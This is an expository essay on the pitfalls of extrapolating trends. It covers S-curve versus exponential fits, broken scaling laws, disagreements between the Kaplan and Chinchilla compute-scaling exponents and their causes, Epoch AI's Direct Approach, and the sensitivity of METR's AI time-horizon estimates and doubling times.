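The straight line was too low for every length of record, and even the 97.5th percentile of its projections was below the true value. Even without noise, this happens because the share falls by about 6% a day over the first six days and the line continues at that rate, reaching 0.11 on day 28. The plateau curve was roughly right on average, but with six days of data its projections ranged from about a quarter of the true value to nearly twice it.

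Inverse projection, which uses the line to estimate when the share will reach a given value, makes the mistake worse. The same line, fitted to six days of noiseless data, predicts that the share will drop to 0.15 on day 23, but the true share never falls below 0.21. A bootstrap would not reveal this error, because it would fit a line with no plateau to every resampled copy of the data.

A trend can also slow down without approaching any limit. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) examined early growth in four systems in which new things replace old ones. A power law in time fitted between 74% and 99% of the newcomers better than an exponential did. To check that the method did not favour power laws, the paper also examined 168 flu outbreaks, which should grow exponentially at first, and the exponential fitted those better. A quantity that grows as the cube of time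 increases eightfold between years 5 and 10. An exponential trend would give another eightfold increase by year 15, but the cube gives only a 3.4-fold increase.

### Breaks in the slope

Some trends follow one straight line for a while and then another. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for AI scaling curves that allows for this. With one break, it is

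y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here a is the limit that y approaches and b sets the height of the curve. The break happens around x = d. Well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, so the part of y above the limit follows a power law with slope −c₀. Well above d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). Smaller values of f make the bend sharper. Each further break multiplies the expression by another bracket with its own three constants.

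The team compared the formula with four simpler ones by fitting all five to smaller training runs and predicting the results of larger runs. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the runners-up did so on 14% and 10%. This is good evidence that many scaling curves are not single power laws. But most of the fits used data from around a break, so the break was already detectable.

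A sharp break, however, can be hard to predict from data that ends before it. The team trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the data included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many training runs, they still needed data up to at least 415 examples.

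The formula shows why. Suppose c₁ is 1 and f is 0.1, which makes the break fairly sharp. At half the input where the break occurs, (1/2)^10 is about 0.001, so the break changes the part of y above the limit by only about 0.01%. No realistic experiment would detect that. If f is 1, the break has already lowered that part of y by a third at the same input, so a gradual bend can give some warning.

In the running example, suppose the slope changes just after the largest test. If it halves, the requirement for a score of 60 rises to 10^15.5, and if it doubles, the requirement falls to 10^6.9. Both cases fit the five tests exactly as well as the unbroken line, because they are identical to it over that range.

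After a break, the forecaster has to decide how much of the old data to keep. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding back the few largest points, then choosing whichever number of breaks, or cutoff for discarding earlier data, predicts them best. This works only if there are enough points after the break to spare some. METR raised the possibility that AI time horizons had begun growing faster in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate was based on only six data points. More flexible formulas also make uncertainty intervals more necessary, yet according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods for extrapolating scaling laws return only a single best curve.

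### Whether to forecast the end of an exponential

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. Some forecasters conclude that a model should include the limit, since a forecast without it will eventually be wrong. They can point to trends that stopped, such as the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because no one found it worthwhile to develop another.

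Others accept that the limit exists but see no use in a formula that requires guessing when the trend will reach it. Fitting an S-curve produces a date, but early data can't support one. A straight line on a logarithmic chart gives no date, which may not matter for forecasts of the next few years. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this side in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, with examples of slowdowns that forecasters repeatedly predicted too early. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* kept projecting that yearly additions of solar power would stop growing, but they kept growing.

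Forecasters have been making the same mistake about oil for longer. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve, the slope of an S-curve, to predict that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues describe how people have steadily predicted an imminent global peak since then, while production kept rising. They also cite a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

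*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend. But the paper measured errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest horizons dominated the result, whereas METR had fitted its trend to the logarithms. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show that a plateau was plausible too.

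A second model treats the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, which gives a reason to expect the trend to flatten. One curve represents the basic abilities of language models, and the other represents the reasoning that developers began training into them in 2024. A product of several S-curves can look exponential as long as a new one takes over whenever an old one flattens, so growth continues only if breakthroughs keep arriving. This model stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and flattens afterwards.

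The single logistic curve failed quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that the longest time horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A logistic curve past its inflection point is above half its ceiling, so if the bend had come before the five-hour model, the ceiling could be no higher than about ten hours, which Opus 4.6 exceeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticizes the measure, reproduced METR's chart up to its last model in May 2026 and still shows an exponential increase. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found no end to the rapid improvement but reported that it was becoming harder to measure.

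A trend can continue on one measure and not on another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

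Alexander picked his examples because the forecasts had failed, so they don't show that straight lines usually predict better. Someone could list just as many trends that broke. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, technologies tended to improve more slowly than the straight line predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years. S-curves also sometimes predict better. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) fitted three curves to the spread of a technology without the data for 2007 to 2014, then predicted those years. The average error was 12% for the logistic curve, 16% for the exponential and 25% for a straight line on ordinary axes. The study assumed values for the logistic curve's ceiling instead of estimating it from the data, which avoids the main weakness of S-curve fits.

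The length of the forecast matters more than which side has the better anecdotes. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In his version, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least t more. After seven years, the chance that it ends within two is 22%, so a short forecast should follow the line. But a quantity that doubles every year takes 20 years to grow a millionfold, and the chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts that much longer is only 26%. The rule assumes that we see the trend at a random point in its life, which is debatable, and the trend could end by speeding up. Still, the rule shows why a good record over one or two years is weak support for a projection across six orders of magnitude.

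Knowledge from outside the data can improve on either rule. The size of the population limits an epidemic, for example. In a simple model where each case would infect three others if no one were immune, the epidemic stops growing once two-thirds of people have been infected. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that AI progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. That forecast may be wrong, but unlike an inflection point from a curve fit, it is based on a cause that others can check.

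Without such knowledge, the forecaster can divide the probability among several formulas. In the running example, suppose the forecaster gives the logarithmic line 50%, the power law 20% and an S-curve with a ceiling below 60 the other 30%. The median requirement is still around 10^9.8, but there is a 30% chance that no amount of input is enough. A 95% interval has no upper end once the forecaster assigns more than 2.5% probability to a ceiling below the target.

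## Projecting the computing power that AI systems will need

Developers can usually afford to train a very large AI model only once, so they choose its size and training data by extrapolating scaling laws from smaller runs. Other forecasters extend these laws much further to estimate how much computing power a system would need to reach a given level of ability. This calculation involves dividing by the laws' exponents, which are small, so small errors in the fitted trend can become large errors in the estimate.

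### The floor, the amplitude and the exponent

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Researchers measure its error with the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. The usual scaling law for the loss is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. L∞ is the floor, which exists because no model could predict every word that people write. The rest is the excess loss. Its amplitude A sets the height of the curve and depends on the unit of C, and the exponent α sets how fast the excess falls. To find the compute for a target loss, solve for C:

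C = (A/(L − L∞))^(1/α)

This is where the factor of 2^(1/α) for halving the excess loss comes from.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published an early and influential set of exponents in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, and fitted power laws with no floor, so the excess loss is the whole loss.

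| Exponent α | Where it comes from | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | Runs that all processed the same amount of text per step | 190,000 times |
| 0.054 | Calculated from the team's other fits | 380,000 times |
| 0.050 | Runs corrected for an inefficient amount of text per step | 1 million times |
| 0.045 | 10% below the previous row, for comparison | 4.9 million times |

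Kaplan and colleagues described the exponents 0.054 and 0.050 as in excellent agreement. They are in excellent agreement for predicting the loss, since the two predictions diverge by less than 3% over a thousandfold increase in compute. But their estimates of the compute needed to halve the loss differ by a factor of 2.8.

Leaving out the floor matters more. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) contrasts Kaplan's exponent of 0.057 with an exponent of 0.178 for a later law that includes a floor. The two laws can look alike over a limited range. On a log-log chart of total loss, a law with a floor has a local slope of α·(L − L∞)/L, where α is the exponent, L is the loss and L∞ is the floor. This slope shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. With an exponent of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82, it matches Kaplan's 0.057 where the loss is 2.67.

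A forecaster at that point who used the straight line would predict that reaching a loss of 2.0 takes 160 times the present compute. According to the law with a floor, it takes 5,700 times. Halving the present loss to 1.34 takes 190,000 times the present compute according to the straight line, but no amount of compute is enough according to the law with a floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data.

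### Two answers about model size

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the best N grows as C^a, the best D grows as C^(1−a).

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.73, and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. After a millionfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 24,000 times larger, and an exponent of 0.50 makes it 1,000 times larger. The higher exponent therefore recommends a model 24 times the size, trained on 1/24 as much text, so the number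 of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of nearly 600.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10^21 operations, and varied the model size within each to find which size gave the lowest loss. They extended the trend to 5.76 × 10^23 operations, about 190 times the largest budget, because DeepMind had used that much compute to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The three methods gave estimates of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the best model size at Gopher's budget.

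To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its computing budget, but it doesn't show that 70 billion parameters was the best size, because the team had only these two runs at that scale. They also found that the best size grew more slowly at high computing budgets, so models sized using their straight line may still be too large.

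The inverse projection, from model size to computing power, is again more sensitive to the exponent. By Hoffmann and colleagues' first method, a model with 10 trillion parameters becomes the best choice at 1.3 × 10^28 operations, about 22,500 times the number used to train Gopher. If we start from the same 67-billion-parameter model, the exponent of 0.46 from their third method would give 53,000 times, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 would give about 950 times.

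### Why the exponents disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it during training, and Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Later experiments suggested other causes.

Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan's count leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a large model this makes little difference, but small models consist mostly of embeddings. Pearce and Song's formula for the total is

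N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. They make up 83% of the total when N is one million and under 5% when it is one billion.

The best model size no longer follows a power law in compute when the parameter count leaves out embeddings. Its local exponent is about 0.76 for tiny models and 0.51 for very large ones, with a bump in between. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law for models in Kaplan's size range, fitted a straight line, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the law they used. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

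Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, began by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changed one part of the method after another. They analysed over 900 training runs. These are the results on one of their two collections of text:

| Method | Exponent a, with 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.999 |
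| Also counting the work done by the model's last layer | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.998 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.997 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team had applied a correction to their raw exponent, which was 0.88.

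Each fault tilted the line because it affected small models more than large ones. Ignoring the last layer understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate is still rising, was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it, which made them look as if they needed more data than they did. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann suspected, accounted for only 0.03 of the difference.

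The R² is at least 0.993 in every row, and the narrow intervals in the first four rows all exclude 0.50. A forecaster with only the first row's data would have seen an almost perfectly straight line with the wrong slope.

Porian and colleagues extended their trend lines to Chinchilla's compute budget, roughly 23,000 times their own largest. They estimated the best model size at 77 billion parameters (interval 70 to 86 billion) using their last method, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion, and at 183 billion (152 to 240 billion) using the method before it. The last method's estimate was remarkably accurate for such a long extrapolation, but the team knew which answer they were trying to explain.

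### What the replication changed

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method fitted a formula for the loss with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^p + B/D^q

If a developer always chooses the best split, model size grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and excess loss falls as C^(−pq/(p+q)). Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to replicate this fit in 2024. Besides the rounded exponent and the implausibly narrow intervals, they found that the fit itself was wrong.

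They recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The exponent for data, q, rose from 0.285 to 0.366, and the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82. The exponent for the best model size was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. The original interval, 0.454 to 0.455, lies more than three standard errors below that. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit and about 20 under the new one, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

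One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the cause was the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. It stopped early on the bootstrap copies too, which explains the narrow interval. The correction brought the third method into line with the other two, which strengthens the case for an exponent near 0.5.

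### How far the fits can be trusted

Repeating an experiment is the most direct way to see how much chance affects an extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues did this with models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, drawing separate samples of 128 runs and fitting a scaling law to each. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mainly because the estimated floor varied greatly between samples. Zhao and Ren's widening band assumes a fixed floor, so it leaves out this source of error.

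The choice of floor can even change which of two designs seems better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model from growing too large or small. The design known as pre-norm did better over the range they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the other one appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger scale, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a common floor. They could not tell from small runs which assumption was right.

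Their scaling laws predicted loss well near the data. A fit to models with up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. That model was eight times larger and, because the training data grew in proportion, used about 60 times the compute. But getting accurate predictions took a lot of tuning. No scaling law was visible when only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings were tried at each model size. One appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

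Small models are the hardest to tune. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9% came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries the same few settings at every size will therefore tend to tune its smallest models least well. This makes the fitted line too steep and the projected computing requirement too low.

Other teams tested their forecasts on much larger models. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, checked theirs against a model with 7.4 billion parameters. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared Hoffmann's formula with one that adds a single exponent k:

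L(N, D) = L∞ + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Otherwise, the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to their own set of runs and to an earlier set called Farseer.

| Runs used in the fit | Held-out runs | Distance | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: 10^18 to 10^20 operations | One model with 7.4 billion parameters | 8 times the compute | 0.03 lower than forecast |
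| Videau and colleagues, own runs: below 10^21 operations | Three runs near 10^22 operations | About 10 times the compute | 5.2% with Hoffmann's formula, 0.7% with the new one |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs: models below 4.5 billion parameters | Seven runs with up to 25 billion parameters | Over 5 times the size, with more data | 2.5% with Hoffmann's formula, 2.3% with the new one |

Because the loss changes slowly with compute, these small errors in the loss correspond to larger errors in compute. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough conversion, although these teams used different models and text. At 10^22 operations, a 5% error in the loss corresponds to a five- to tenfold difference in the compute needed to reach it, and a 0.7% error corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. Chen and colleagues' error of 0.03 in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.4.

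The new formula does much better on Videau and colleagues' own runs, but on the Farseer runs its advantage almost disappears at the farthest extrapolation. The two sets have only three and seven held-out runs, too few to show which result is typical. Hoffmann's formula closely fit runs inside the range of the team's own data, with an R² of 0.992, even though its error outside that range was 5.2%. The choice of formula also affects how developers would spend their money, because at the budgets of the largest AI companies, the two formulas' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100.

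The choice of runs can make a fit unreliable even when the formula is right. Many developers keep the number of tokens per parameter constant, which makes D a fixed multiple of N. Both terms in Hoffmann's formula are then powers of N with similar exponents, so increasing one and decreasing the other can leave the total almost unchanged. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines such fits by using them to predict runs with other ratios.

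Kaplan's formula for size and data had a typical error of 0.366, compared with 0.242 for Hoffmann's. The standard deviations calculated from the fits were only 0.049 and 0.048, so the real errors were five to seven times as large as the fits implied. For Kaplan's formula, the paper attributes the error to bias, partly because some of the fits never moved away from their starting values. Varying the ratio in the small runs is a precaution that takes little computing power, for anyone who might want to change the ratio in the large run.

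### An early limit that came sooner than expected

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws would eventually conflict. One gave the loss for a compute budget, and the other gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. Their rule increased the data so slowly as compute grew that the first law would at some point predict a loss below the minimum given by the second. They put this point at about 10^24 operations and a trillion parameters, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier.

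They warned, rightly, that the estimate could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. Recalculating the crossing from the rounded constants in their paper gives about 10^25 operations. The result is sensitive to rounding because the calculation divides by the difference between the two curves' exponents, which is only about 0.025.

In 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its trend lines crossed, at about 10^24 operations, as many orders of magnitude away. By 2022, Gopher and Chinchilla had each used more than half that many operations. But Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of a trillion, and it was trained on far more text per parameter than the paper's rule for dividing computing power between model size and data allowed. The conflict between the trend lines came largely from that rule, which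 developers could change, so the crossing was a poor guide to where language models would stop improving.

### From loss to ability

Most people who ask how much compute a future system will need are interested in what it can do, and the loss is only a proxy for that. According to Lourie and colleagues, models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learn from the same data. Forecasting the score on a particular task is harder. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Averages over many tasks can be more predictable. Chen and colleagues predicted a score of 0.384 for their 7.4-billion-parameter model on CORE, a collection of benchmarks, and it scored 0.387.

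Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to infer a model's ability from its loss, without using benchmarks. It estimates how much compute a model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from a human expert's. Epoch AI argues that if no judge could tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model would be as competent as the scientist at that task. Epoch AI intended the estimate as an upper bound, because a model might learn to do the work with less training than it would need to imitate people so closely.

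The excess loss measures how easy the model is to detect. Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely both the model and a human would be to write any text. Each token of human writing then shifts the judge's log odds towards "human" by an amount that averages to the model's excess loss. This assumes that the fitted floor is the true unpredictability of human writing. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs a total shift of ln(9), or 2.2. The number of tokens needed is roughly

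K = 2.2/(L − L∞)

Under the refitted scaling law, Chinchilla's excess loss was 0.157, so an ideal judge would need only about 14 tokens to tell its text from human writing. For the judge to need all of a 10,000-token paper, a model's excess loss would have to be 0.00022, about 700 times lower.

Real judges are less perceptive than the ideal judge, and the Direct Approach allows for that. If a person needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge, the model can have ten times the excess loss. The table gives the training compute needed to fool each of three judges for 10,000 tokens, using the two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

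| Text the judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Operations, refitted law | Operations, original fit |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10^39.8 | 10^43.2 |
| 10 times as much | 10^34.2 | 10^36.7 |
| 100 times as much | 10^28.6 | 10^30.3 |

Chinchilla's training took about 10^23.8 operations. Each tenfold change in the assumed skill of the human judge changes the refitted law's compute estimate by a factor of 400,000, so this assumption affects the estimate more than anything measured in the training runs. The choice of fit changes it by another factor of between 50 and 2,700.

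Uncertainty about the floor is a further problem. Even in the last row, the model's loss has to come within 0.022 of the floor, which is less than Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error of 0.03 for the floor itself. The method makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone who disagrees about the judge can substitute another figure. But its bound on required compute is only as reliable as a power law extended by nearly five orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and by many more if the judge is more perceptive.

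### When a new method moves the curve

A scaling law describes one way of building and training models. A better method can lower the amplitude, which reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every loss. If it raises the exponent instead, the saving grows with scale.

Chen and colleagues found changes in a model's design that affected the exponent, although researchers have generally expected such changes to affect only the amplitude. In the most successful design, training starts with a shallower model, then copies some of its layers partway through to make it deeper. This design matched the loss of a standard model trained with 10^18 operations using 1.30 times less compute, and of one trained with 10^20 operations using 1.55 times less. The team projects that it would need 2.7 times less compute at 10^25 operations, but the projection extends five orders of magnitude beyond the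 runs in the fit and assumes that both designs have the same floor.

The improvement was also easy to miss. With a simpler design change, the gain in the exponent vanished when the team reused the standard model's training settings. An advantage at small scale can also reverse at larger scale. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, calls this a scaling law crossover and gives three examples of methods that helped small language models but not larger ones. A developer who picks a method from small runs may therefore choose the one that performs worse at large scale.

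Over several years, improvements in method can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Chen and colleagues' 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the estimated CORE score of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, with about 20 times less compute. The two models learned from different data, so the new design explains only part of the reduction. But to someone in 2020 forecasting how much compute that score would take in 2026, better data would have mattered just as much as a better design.

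Human forecasters have underestimated such gains too. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, so a chart of scores against compute would have given no reason to expect an improvement.

Charts of scores against the logarithm of cost often combine points from different models. On the ARC-AGI chart that Forethought discusses, a line from o1 to the later o3 reflects both a better model and more spending. Only points from the same model at different budgets show the effect of spending alone.

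The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the five tests took place in order, and that before each new test the developers improved the method by enough to add one point at any input. Of the 5.1 points gained per order of magnitude, only 4.1 then came from the larger input. With the method frozen at its latest version, the line is

y = 14.2 + 4.1·log10(x)

and it reaches 60 at an input of about 150 billion, roughly 25 times the original 5.8 billion. The original figure is right only if the developers keep finding another point's worth of improvement for every tenfold increase in input. If they find improvements faster than that, the requirement will be lower, and nothing in the five scores indicates which will happen.

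## Projecting the length of tasks that AI can complete

If forecasters plot ability against release date, they don't have to separate better methods from larger budgets, since newer models usually benefit from both. The best-known trend of this kind is in METR's time horizons, which measure a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can do. METR first uses each model's successes and failures to fit its horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Forecasters have to know the errors of both fits, because they can't infer much about the slope from one model's horizon, or about where the line starts from the slope, even if those estimates are accurate.

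### From successes and failures to a horizon

METR's early 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight.

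METR assumes that the probability of success p falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and β sets how sharply success falls. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The fitted curve gives the model a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task. The suite contains no tasks long enough for the model to fail nearly every time, so the data hardly constrain the curve for very long tasks.

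METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the observed results most probable. This method penalises confident mistakes heavily. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds −ln(0.001), or 6.9, to the negative log-likelihood, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. AI models do sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

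In an analysis for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Its estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not independent evidence about a model. METR acknowledges that doing better on tasks so long that a model succeeds only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon.

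Repeating a task also adds less information than it seems to. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian calculate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% actually are. Adding new tasks would therefore narrow the uncertainty much more than repeating the same ones.

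### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend line has the form

log2(h) = a + t/T

where t is now the model's release date and T is the doubling time. Using base 2 means that the line rises by one for every doubling. In its 2025 paper, METR compared this exponential trend with a straight line on ordinary axes and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either.

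Ordinary least squares gives every horizon equal weight, even though some are less reliable than others. The interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, a factor of about four. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. The newest models' horizons are the least certain, but they have the most influence on the slope because they are at the end of the line.

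METR calculates its intervals for the doubling time by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and attempts. The intervals account for the possibility that a different set of tasks would have given different horizons, but not for a change in the trend after the last model measured. The table gives the estimates METR published in early 2026, when it replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228.

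| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time in days | Interval | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | old | 196 | 162 to 223 | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 | 129 to 211 | 21 times |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 | 107 to 161 | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 | – | 104 times |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 | – | 300 times |

The choice of starting year changes the two-year projection more than the choice of tasks does. Even within the third row, the interval for the doubling time corresponds to growth of 23 to 113 times. A forecaster who believes progress sped up in 2024 has a reason to use the last row, but that row is based on less than two years of models.

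Rounding the doubling time also affects the projection. METR describes 196 days as 7 months, although it is closer to six and a half. Over five years, a doubling time of 196 days gives growth of about 640 times, while one of 7 months gives about 380 times.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the horizons and the trend together, using a Bayesian model with four different shapes for the trend. All four fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Better estimates of past horizons would help to choose between such curves only if the curves differ over the dates already covered.

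### Seven months or 3.6 months

METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 7 months. Kinniment and colleagues published an update for METR on 20 November 2026, with new tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

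| Projection | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after two years | 11 times | 100 times |
| Growth after five years | 380 times | 104,000 times |
| Time from 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) | 27 months | 14 months |
| Time from 12 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) | 52 months | 27 months |

The two trends differ much less on when AI will reach a given task length than on the task length it will reach by a given date. The slower trend takes 1.94 times as long to reach any given length, because that is the ratio of the two doubling times. The ratio between the projected task lengths, however, doubles every 7.4 months. Either trend gives a usable rough estimate of when AI will manage month-long projects, but neither supports a statement about how long a task AI will complete in 2031.

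If the latest models are at 40 hours, a working month is about two doublings away. That would take 14 months on the slower trend and 7 on the faster one.

The slope has to come from a whole series of models tested in the same way, because the two most recent figures alone don't determine it reliably. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, and about nine and a half months passed between the release of Opus 4.6 in February and METR's update, which suggests a doubling time of at most five and a half months. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the same calculation gives 3.3 months, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth at all. The 12-hour and 40-hour figures also come from different sets of tasks.

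### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

Barry concentrated on Opus 4.6 because it then had the longest horizon, so its result depended most on assumptions about the curve.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Other reasonable success curves | up to 35% lower |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | roughly 10% to 15% lower |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
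| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
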